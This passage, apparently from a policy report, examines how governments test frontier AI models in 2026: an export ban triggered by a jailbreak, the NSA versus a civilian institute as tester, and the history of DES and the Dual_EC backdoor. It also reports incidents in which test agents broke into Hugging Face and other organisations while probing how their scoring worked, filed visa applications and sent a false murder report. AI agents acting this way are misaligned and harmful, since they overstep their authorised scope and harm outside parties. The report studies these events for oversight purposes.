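Anthropic has since proposed a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's account of the evidence is right, the Amazon method would score low on the first two criteria but probably high on ease of discovery, since asking a model to fix code takes no special knowledge. A shared scale would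 be useful to governments as well as companies, but governments would need someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

#### The security experts' letter and the NSA's own access

In a letter, more than 100 security experts and company leaders, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked for this directive to be lifted and called the Mythos models "not uniquely good" at hacking. AP reported that many signatories used other models for security work, including open ones. They thought it dangerous to take away the best defensive tools "without a good reason" while America's adversaries advanced.

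The letter's arguments are in tension. If other models are nearly as good as Fable 5, attackers gain little from it, but defenders also lose little without it. The letter is most persuasive about whom the ban would hurt. An American hospital that obeyed it would lose a tool, while a foreign intelligence service could keep using whatever else it had.

Even parts of the NSA, the agency at the centre of the new system, lost access to Mythos 5. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported the loss in late June, less than three weeks after President Trump had told officials in NSPM-11 to make advanced models widely available for national security work. The White House directive limiting access may not have been the only cause, since it was aimed at foreigners and the government was also in a separate dispute with Anthropic over the supply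 chain label.

#### How it ended

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026) but kept Fable 5 off the market. On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. According to the company, the government's civilian testers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", although a weakness in the old ones had led to the ban. CAISI published no report of its own, so its view is known only through Anthropic.

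The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, computing power for tests and prompt warnings of serious misuse. DW, citing Reuters, reported that Lutnick's letter lifting the controls mentioned Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks and deal with them. Noqta (2026), a Tunisian technology site, reported that he also warned he could restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

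In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Section 3 of the executive order says it does not require approval. The directive didn't break the order, because the ban on licensing applies only to powers under that section, not to older laws such as those on exports. Still, a developer who read "voluntary" in the order could have been badly misled about what the government might do.

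### Speed, legal force and the right to object

| | Private repair | Designation | Export directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | One business day for the ChatGPT Agent flaws; a redesign takes longer | Up to 30 days of early access; no public deadline for the NSA's decision | About 90 minutes to comply; 18 days until the government lifted it |
| Legal force | None | The NSA can apply the label without consent, but cannot demand the model | Binding, with criminal and civil penalties |
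| What the developer can contest | Whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and how to fix it | The terms of access, but not the secret benchmark; no formal appeal | The facts and the law, by applying for a licence, negotiating or suing |

Suing over an export directive is of limited use to a company. The 2018 export control law exempts the department's decisions from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency in court. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers, but it would lose customers while it waited for a ruling. When Anthropic received a directive, it complied and negotiated.

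Emergencies may justify acting before a developer can respond. If a public model gave thousands of people a working way to attack power stations, waiting 30 days would be reckless. The government has not shown that Fable 5 was such an emergency. It used its fastest and strongest power without first giving the developer its evidence in writing, then took more than two weeks to undo the result.

The episode could also affect how willingly companies share what they find. Anthropic offered the government more access afterwards, so the threat of compulsion may make developers more cooperative. But a company that finds a minor weakness in its own model, or a customer's, now has reason to fear that reporting it will take the product off the market, and private repair depends on early reporting.

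Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a law with a transparent process based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with disclosure and access to the courts. De Mooy would add written reasons for each decision and an appeal to a different authority. An agency could meet all of these conditions and still keep its test questions secret, if someone with a security clearance and no stake in the original decision could read the evidence.

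## Whether an intelligence agency or a civilian institute should run the tests

Under the June 2026 executive order, the NSA helps write the secret test of AI models' hacking ability and decides which models exceed the threshold. CAISI, a civilian centre that published much of its work, had been the government's main tester until then. OpenAI and others argue that a civilian agency should evaluate the models, according to Horizon, while some senior officials have pushed for security agencies to have more say.

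### The case for an intelligence agency

The NSA routinely breaks into well-defended networks. Its hackers have to evade defenders who are looking for them, a skill that AISI's cyber ranges barely tested. The agency's director is also responsible for the security of classified and military networks. People with this experience can judge whether a model's attack would work on a carefully run network or only in a simulation. Horizon notes that the NSA's AI Security Center has reportedly worked with CAISI on evaluations.

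The NSA can also change a test quickly when attackers change their methods. Suppose its analysts learn in March that a hostile state has started breaking into hospitals through their backup software. NSA testers could add similar software to the benchmark in April without asking anyone to declassify what the analysts learned. A civilian institute would have to wait for the NSA to share the information, and might never get it.

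Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, which hostile states would try hard to steal. The NSA already has guarded buildings and cleared staff, which a civilian institute would have to build up or borrow. FAS's proposal for a larger civilian centre includes a computing site cut off from outside networks and able to withstand attacks by states. The site might need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, but setting up the whole centre would cost an estimated $155 million to $275 million.

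But the NSA's own security has failed badly. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied a huge number of its documents, and starting in 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of its hacking tools.

A classified benchmark keeps attackers from learning which methods the government can detect. Hickok (2026) accepts this reason for secrecy in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, although she opposes the NSA's role. Secrecy also stops developers from training a model to pass the test, but a civilian body can prevent that too. In July 2026, NIST launched a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The NSA's advantage over a civilian body is that it can base questions on current intelligence and keep those questions from foreign spies.

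### The case for a civilian institute

Because CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, readers could see how little the hacking tests counted toward the overall score and look at their results separately. If the NSA had done the evaluation in secret, outsiders might have heard only that the model was above or below a threshold.

Hickok compares the NSA's role with how governments approve drugs and check car safety. There, officials publish criteria, invite comments and keep records that courts and independent experts can later examine. She points out that the executive order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The comparison with cars is limited, because publishing a hacking test, unlike publishing a crash test, might help an attacker unless officials left out the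 questions.

AI companies also know and trust CAISI. They have often given it models with the safeguards removed, which they might hesitate to give to an agency that hacks foreign governments. In June 2026 OpenAI called for CAISI to get more money and responsibilities. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the centre could run sophisticated tests and had good relationships with leading companies, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

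OpenAI had its own reasons to defend CAISI. The centre cannot block a release, while companies feared that national security officials would judge their models risky and delay them. The companies' support is good evidence that they will cooperate with CAISI, but weak evidence that its tests are strict enough.

Foreign customers may also prefer a civilian tester. Hickok expects very few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them. A civilian institute can use an intelligence agency's knowledge without becoming part of the agency. Britain's AISI, for example, gets help from GCHQ's cyber defenders but answers to ministers and publishes many of its results.

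### Flaws an agency may want to keep

An agency that tests AI models on real software will learn about flaws nobody has repaired. The NSA has a conflict of interest in deciding whether to tell the software's maker, because a repair would protect both the American networks it defends and the foreign networks it breaks into. A civilian institute does not have this conflict because it does not break into foreign networks.

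The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. It warned Microsoft only after losing control of the tool that exploited the flaw. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, attackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used the tool to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Many victims had not installed the patch. Earlier disclosure would have given them more time to do so, but might not have protected all of them.

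The American government decides what to do with such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under a charter that the White House published in 2017. It works roughly like this:

1. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the software's maker reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs. The agency recommends either telling the maker or keeping the flaw secret.
2. The secretariat alerts the other agencies within one business day, and they have five business days to agree or object.
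3. If an agency objects, specialists from both sides have seven business days to reach agreement.
4. An Equities Review Board settles the remaining disputes, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that loses can appeal to more senior officials.
5. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tries to inform the maker within seven business days. If the board chooses secrecy, it must reconsider the decision every year.

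The board includes the Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security departments as well as the Defense Department and the CIA. Its members consider how many people use the affected software, how likely others are to find the flaw and how useful the flaw would be for spying. The charter says disclosure is usually in the national interest.

Outsiders have little evidence of how well this works. The government said it had disclosed 39 flaws to their makers in 2023, but not how many it had withheld. The charter allows exceptions for flaws covered by agreements with companies or foreign partners. An AI company that gives the NSA early access to a model should therefore check that their agreement does not let the agency withhold flaws the model finds.

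AI could also overwhelm the process. Suppose an AI model helped the NSA find 2,000 flaws a year, and the agencies could not agree on one in ten. A board that met monthly would have to settle about 17 disputes at each meeting, many technically difficult. The agencies would need to hire more specialists or agree in advance to disclose whole classes of flaws.

A civilian tester could usually avoid the queue because the charter exempts flaws that researchers plan to disclose quickly. CAISI, for example, quickly disclosed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

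### What the NSA did to encryption standards

The NSA has faced a similar conflict of interest over encryption. It wanted Americans to have good encryption, but it also wanted to read foreigners' messages, and both groups could use the same published standards.

#### DES

In the 1970s NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, asked for a cipher that banks and government offices could use for sensitive but unclassified data. IBM submitted one, the NSA examined it, and in 1977 it became the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

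The NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis before the Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir described it publicly around 1990. The method attacks a cipher by comparing how small changes to a message alter the encrypted result. Biham and Shamir found DES surprisingly resistant to it.

Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES at IBM, explained in 1994 that his team had discovered differential cryptanalysis by 1974, designed the cipher to withstand it and kept quiet at the NSA's request. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency worked closely with IBM to strengthen DES. It is unclear how much credit each deserves, but they made the cipher stronger than outsiders could have known. Because they kept the attack secret, other designers went on publishing ciphers that it could break.

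According to the same history, the NSA tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key, the secret number that unlocks a message, from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so someone trying every key had 1/256 as many to try as with 64 bits.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, cryptographers at Stanford University, warned in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find an encryption key in about a day. An intelligence agency could afford such a machine, but an ordinary criminal could not. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000.

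#### Dual_EC

The later case reflects much worse on the NSA. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC, a method the NSA had promoted for generating the unpredictable numbers that encryption depends on. Dual_EC used two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and nobody had publicly explained how its designers chose them.

In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed how the points P and Q could hide a weakness. A computer can easily multiply a point on an elliptic curve by a number, but it cannot feasibly work backwards to find the number. At each step, the generator uses a secret number, s, taking its output from the point sQ and its next secret number from sP.

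If whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ, that person can predict all the later outputs, which look random to everyone else. They can work out sQ from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the few digits that the generator leaves out. Multiplying sQ by d then gives sP, which reveals the next secret number.

In 2013 news organisations reported, citing documents Edward Snowden had taken, that the NSA had deliberately weakened encryption standards. That September NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC, a random number generator in one of its standards, and it withdrew the generator the next year. The NSA had also reportedly paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products, though RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. Nobody outside the NSA has proved that the agency knows the secret number that would let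 it predict Dual_EC's output, but the circumstantial evidence is strong.

Attackers can also exploit a hidden weakness. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper discovered that intruders had altered its firewall software, which used Dual_EC. They had replaced Q with a point of their own, which probably let them read traffic that Juniper's customers thought was private.

#### What this means for AI tests

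DES supports the argument that the NSA has unusual technical depth, since the agency's specialists knew of an important attack well over a decade before the public did. DES's short key and Dual_EC show that the agency may use that knowledge against the people who rely on its advice.

But NIST published both standards, so publication by a civilian agency was not enough to protect users. Outside experts who reviewed the Dual_EC affair in 2014 told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. An AI institute with too few hackers and biologists of its own would also struggle to judge an intelligence agency's advice.

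Publishing the standards helped more, because it let Diffie and Hellman criticise the short key in DES and let Shumow and Ferguson find the weakness in Dual_EC. Outside researchers could not examine a classified AI benchmark in the same way.

The danger of having the NSA run the tests is that it might judge a model by whether it wants to use the model or deny it to others, though there is no public evidence that it has done this. The harm from a bad benchmark would differ from that of a bad cipher, which can expose the messages people use it to protect.

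### The contest over CAISI in 2026

The White House had started to intervene in CAISI before the executive order. In April 2026 it removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job, according to a letter from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China (Khanna, 2026). Burns had worked at Anthropic, and some officials thought he was removed because of the administration's feud with the company. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. By November CAISI still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was standing in.

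White House officials also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of new testing agreements, Hindustan Times reported, though copies stayed online elsewhere.

In June, days after President Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the order. Unnamed sources said that Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had wanted security to count for more in the evaluations. Other officials were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together.

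The halt was only partial. CAISI continued to test models for the government, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July. But Khanna complained in August that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration had told the centre, in its own AI Action Plan, to study both and publish the results where appropriate. Such findings would hardly help hackers, so the need to protect hacking tests does not explain the omission.

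In October the White House planned to move three senior officials from the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to its own offices. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had led to the move.

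In November two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration would change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

These events support part of the case for a civilian tester, because the public lost useful reports when security officials gained influence. But the published accounts describe pressure from the White House and the Treasury, and none shows the NSA trying to displace CAISI. A president who can remove a director within days can control a civilian institute without giving its work to an intelligence agency. Congress could make that harder by setting out CAISI's duties in law, and members of both parties had introduced bills to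 do so by 2025.

CAISSI has kept its testing role. In October, CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) still called it the administration's main body for evaluating AI models.

### What security experts said in a survey

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, surveyed 111 national security experts between late April and mid-July 2026. The experts worried that the government could not check AI companies' claims about their models, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They blamed years of low spending on testing, a lack of independent evaluation and the absence of reliable benchmarks.

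They also worried that the government relied too much on the industry's expertise. This could lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency starts to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee. Either kind of tester faces this risk, because CAISI depends on companies to provide models voluntarily and the NSA wants to use those models in its own work.

About a quarter of the experts wanted federal requirements that applied to every sector, 31% preferred separate rules for each sector, and 36% wanted a mixture. Even if the institute had chosen its 111 respondents at random, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, so the differences between the groups are too small to show which view is most common among security experts.

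The survey provides stronger evidence that security experts want the government to do its own tests than it does about who should run them. Some respondents may also have answered before the June order gave the NSA its new role.

### Proposed checks and what they would cost

#### Independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides whether a model has met it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres check the tests. The Defense Department would appoint the centres, and cleared government officials would still make the final decision.

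The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. The last would be a poor choice because the NSA sponsors it.

The Federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department. No developer would have to wait if the centres only checked each new version of the benchmark before the NSA used it. Repeating the tests on every model as well would use up part of the government's 30 days of early access.

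#### Published criteria for trusted partners

A bank that becomes a trusted partner can start fixing its weaknesses while its competitors wait for the model. The government has published no criteria for choosing partners, so a company that officials reject cannot tell whether it failed a security check or lacked connections.

The Federation wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and write public criteria for granting organisations access to the model based on what they do. A small water company might qualify because thousands of people depend on it, even if it has far fewer customers than a national bank. But small organisations often have weak security, and each additional partner creates another opportunity for someone to steal or misuse access to the model. NIST could reduce that risk by requiring partners to meet basic security standards, though some of the organisations that most need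 help would then fail to qualify.

#### Reports to Congress

Reports to Congress would be a small burden by comparison. In August 2026, five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of how it decides to restrict models, with a classified annex if necessary (MeriTalk, *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). They also asked which agencies and officials were responsible for judging models' risks (U.S. Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). FAS had proposed annual reports from an enlarged CAISI, with a review by the Government Accountability Office after three years and a National Academies study of whether CAISI's tests were scientifically sound.

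In 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the DES cipher and published a short summary saying that the NSA had not tampered with its design. The committee did not publish the evidence, so many cryptographers remained suspicious for years, although Coppersmith's later account supports its conclusion. A similar report on AI tests would persuade more people if it included figures they could check, such as how many models the NSA had tested and how often a second team had reached a different result.

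#### The Cantwell–Rounds letter

On 13 October 2026, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, the Republican chair of the Senate's military cyber subcommittee, proposed a larger civilian system. They wrote to Kratsios and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom President Trump had just put in charge of AI policy. They wanted CAISSI to have enough money and expertise to keep up with new models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

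CAISSI would lead work on safety standards. With the Energy Department and its national laboratories, it would test models for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and for attempts to escape a test environment. The NSA would help develop standards and testing facilities for defensive AI tools. This would use the agency's skills without having it decide which models are dangerous.

The senators also want to open testing to universities, independent researchers and qualified companies. AI companies usually choose their own outside testers. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in September that METR had investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents only because OpenAI invited it to do so. Non-disclosure agreements also limited what METR's researchers could say.

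The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays may be reluctant to deliver bad news.

More testers would make it easier to catch mistakes but would also give thieves more targets. Many universities could not protect an unreleased model from a hostile state. They could test it at a national laboratory or through remote access that doesn't give them the weights, but this would cost more and limit some experiments. The letter also calls for a much larger role for CAISSI, which Congress would have to fund.

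#### Mandatory review by the NSA

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed a very different system in November. Under their bill, the Commerce Department would write rules with the NSA and other security officials. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His argument is stronger against relying on private testers than against relying on CAISSI, which can already arrange classified tests.

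Unlike the executive order, the bill covers chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. The NSA would need a lot of help with these weapons, because its expertise is in codes and computers. The weapons laboratories have more suitable specialists. Kratsios himself suggested in 2025 that the Energy Department, the military or the intelligence agencies could evaluate such risks.

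The NSA would have 30 days for each review and could get 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but it could also let a dangerous model reach the public because the agency was short of staff.

The bill would also worsen the conflict of interest, since an agency that wanted to exploit a model's discoveries would have a say in when everyone else could use the model. Congress could reduce the conflict by leaving the NSA to run the cyber tests but giving the final decision to an official who does not oversee hacking operations.

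## What a focus on deliberate misuse leaves out

The Gottheimer–Lawler bill covers dangers ranging from hacking to radiological weapons, all of which involve a person who wants to cause harm. Security specialists spend their careers studying such people, so they examine a new model by asking who would misuse it and how. A government that takes most of its advice from them will hear much more about attackers than about unintended harm.

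The choice of experts influences which dangers a government finds. This selection effect can occur even if every expert is careful and honest. For example, an institute that hires hackers will build good hacking tests, the tests will make hacking the best-documented danger, and that evidence will then justify hiring more hackers.

### Harms without an attacker

Suppose a company uses an AI model to sort job applications, and the model rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. A threat model is little help because there is no attacker to describe. Testers have no uplift to measure because nobody is trying to discriminate, and a filter that blocks harmful requests will allow a request to rank applicants.

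In the invented five-step attack used earlier to explain bottlenecks, about 18 of 1,000 would-be attackers succeeded. If a hiring tool screened a million applicants and wrongly rejected 1% of them, it would harm 10,000 people without anyone trying to cause harm. Each rejection does far less damage than an attack on a hospital, but a specialist who looks for rare disasters could miss the problem.

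The specialists' question is even less suited to effects on jobs. An employer who stops hiring beginners because AI does their work is using the product as its developer intended. Economists can see the effect only in employment records, after many companies have adopted the technology, so no test before release would reveal it.

| Harm | Hostile user? | What security specialists can offer | Other expertise needed |
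|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses a model to break into a hospital | Yes | Threat models, cyber ranges, incident response | Knowledge of the model |
| An AI agent breaks into a company during a test | No | Containment, incident response, investigation | Research on why models exceed their instructions |
| A hiring tool discriminates against women | No | Very little | Statistics, employment law |
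| Companies hire fewer beginners | No | Very little | Labour economics |

Of the unintended harms, the runaway agent is closest to what security specialists already know. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control over AI as a national security threat that governments should prepare for. A specialist can study it by treating the model as the suspect, much as a spy agency guards against its own employees. That approach doesn't help with the hiring tool, which does exactly what its user asked.

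### Criticism of AISI's new name

AISI's change of name in February 2025 drew criticism from several sources. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London organisation that studies how AI affects society, objected to the loss of work on bias and said the change could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", including some that the government had promised to tackle through AISI. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that AISI had previously invited grant applications on such subjects.

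Peter Kyle, the science secretary, answered part of this in his letter to Parliament, where he named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI, as one of his department's own programmes on bias. The prime minister broke up that department in July 2026, which makes it harder to tell who is now responsible for the work.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, had earlier been due to lead a security consultancy's work for AISI's predecessor. Khlaaf (2025) feared that officials would use superficial tests "under the banner of security" to declare AI ready for military use. She argued that AI models have security weaknesses of their own and can leak sensitive training data. She also wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships, which would be difficult for AISI because it relies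 on companies to give it access to their models.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes the use of AI, thought AISI's remit already focused too much on risk. It wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good ways of using AI, according to ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025).

Scholars of international relations have a broader objection to treating problems as security matters. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out the theory of securitisation, which holds that when leaders call something a threat to survival, they are also asking the public to accept emergency measures that ordinary politics would reject. The June 2026 export directive against Anthropic fits this description well, because the commerce secretary cited foreign military intelligence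 but published no evidence. The theory explains how officials justify such measures, but it can't be used to judge whether the threat is real.

In 1990, the American political scientist Daniel Deudney argued against treating pollution as a national security problem because military threats are intentional, while pollution is mostly a side effect of things people do for other reasons. He thought security organisations are built around enemies and secrecy, neither of which helps much with pollution. Discrimination and job losses caused by AI are also mostly side effects.

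### What AISI studied after the renaming

A practical defence of the narrower remit is that an institute that promises to deal with hackers and terrorists may find it easier to get money from ministers, models from companies and staff from the intelligence agencies. The politics of early 2025 make this plausible. In the week of the renaming, US Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025).

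AISI has done well since then. The government promised it more money in October 2026, and in May it announced a partnership with Microsoft, according to the AI Security Institute. But AISI was already attracting researchers and testing companies' models under the old name. By 2026, ministers also had much more reason to worry about hacking. The new name may have helped, but nobody can separate its effect from these other causes.

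The remit also turned out to be broader than the critics feared. A few months after Meyer wrote that AISI no longer seemed to be focusing on the danger of AI "running amok", UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* listed autonomous systems among six areas of risk. The team working on autonomous systems had borrowed methods from the nuclear and aviation industries. One was fault tree analysis, in which engineers start with an accident and work backwards through the failures that could cause it, without having to assume an attacker. UK AISI explained on the forum LessWrong that it had also set up an alignment team to study systems that pursue a harmful course outside human control.

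In its December 2025 trends report, the UK AI Security Institute published results on several harms that need no hostile user:

- **Self-replication.** Models' success at simplified versions of the steps needed to copy themselves to other computers rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at making the copies and keeping them running.
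- **Hiding abilities.** AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for models that had deliberately performed badly. It found none, though its method could have missed models that hid their reasoning.
- **Emotional dependence.** In a survey of 2,028 people in Britain, 33% had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, and 4% did so every day.
- **Political information.** About 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In an experiment, chatbots and ordinary internet searches had almost the same effect on what people knew.

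Critics were right about bias, which does not appear among the six areas in the research agenda. Work on jobs is harder to judge, because AISI's agenda mentioned threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market, but the trends report concentrated on effects closely tied to what models can do, "as opposed to more diffuse economic or environmental effects". So AISI still worked on unintended harms that it could study by testing a model or its users, but did much less on those that require years of data about a whole society.

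### The summer of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI determined that its agents were probably responsible. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and concluded that they had mainly been trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

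At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during evaluations that were set up incorrectly. AISI had a similar failure when agents in its cyber tests acted against real people and organisations.

Anthropic later found incidents of a different kind. Its agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department during testing, one in May and 19 in August, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The State Department processed none of them, and the agents had not broken into its systems. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false report of a murder, the Polish broadcaster RMF FM reported in RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Anthropic detected these incidents only in late September.

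#### What security specialists already knew how to do

Several security skills worked just as well when there was no hostile user. One is containment, which means limiting what a program can reach and watching what it does. The controls that AISI added with the NCSC's help would work much the same way against a human intruder.

Expertise in incident response was also relevant, because the organisations affected needed the same help as a company hit by criminals would. MeriTalk (2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said the government had told Anthropic to help those organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat.

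Investigators may find an AI agent easier to study than a person. METR found that OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, whereas a human gang tries to leave little evidence. However, an agent's written explanation of an action may not give the real cause.

#### Which assumptions failed

Testers often run models with the safeguards off, so a leak in the test environment releases a model when it is most dangerous. They had assumed that testing was the safe stage. Better safeguards against misuse might not have helped, because no one had made a malicious request for the model to refuse.

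Assumptions about motive also misled people. An investigator who finds intruders in a company's network normally looks for someone who wants money or secrets, and few would suspect an AI agent trying to do well on a test. Governments deter human hackers with arrests and sanctions, but these don't deter an AI agent, so governments have to put any pressure on its developer.

The visa applications show the limits of looking for break-ins. The agents used a public web form, as any applicant would, so someone watching the State Department's network for intruders would have seen nothing unusual. A false murder report could also send armed police to an innocent person's home without any hacking.

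### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Clayton's three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

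Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, Hindustan Times reported. The NSA and the health department also have seats, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice advises on national security, according to *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, an article by the Croatian news site N1 that summarised a charter that Politico obtained.

DiMolfetta (2026) observed in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the appointment put the intelligence chief in charge of broad domestic technology and economic policy. But Clayton is an unusual intelligence chief. He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and he had his Senate hearing for the intelligence job only in July 2026. He has pointed to how financial regulators manage risk as an example for AI. None of the Force's four leaders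 is a biologist or an AI researcher, so they will depend on the agencies for technical advice.

#### What it is studying

The Force has 120 days to report, so its recommendations would be due around 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Wiles can extend its work or pass it to another agency. The Force's subjects include cyber security, biosecurity, the water supply, standards for advanced models, threats to civil liberties and the harm that too much regulation might do.

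It is also examining whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round safeguards. That list would cover the break-in at Hugging Face. It might not cover the visa applications, since nobody hacked anything or attacked a safeguard. A rule requiring companies to report any unauthorised action by a model in the outside world would better fit what happened in 2026.

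After Anthropic reported the visa applications, the Force declared that reporting such incidents to the government and repairing the harm was a national security duty and "not optional". It named no penalty and did not explain how officials would check compliance. On 17 October Clayton said of an agent that hacks a website, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He also said that mandatory reporting was still under consideration, so the Force's declaration seems to have had no specific law behind it.

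The government could learn from aviation, where NASA has run a confidential system since 1976 through which American pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes. Aviation regulators generally don't fine people who promptly report an unintentional violation, and NASA publishes the lessons without names. The Force instead warned that it would not tolerate late reports. Such a threat may lead companies to report incidents faster when they know the incidents will become public, but it may also discourage engineers from looking hard for other incidents.

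Kupor said the government wanted to verify companies' safety claims itself and was not "just going to sit around and wait" for them, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He opposed a general slowdown in AI development because rival countries would carry on.

#### Criticism, and what happened next

Democrats doubted a task force could replace binding rules. Representative Lori Trahan said the Force had no durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. A new president could abolish the Force at once, but a reporting law would remain until Congress repealed it. Democrats won new majorities in November, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicted they would investigate AI companies' dealings with the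 administration.

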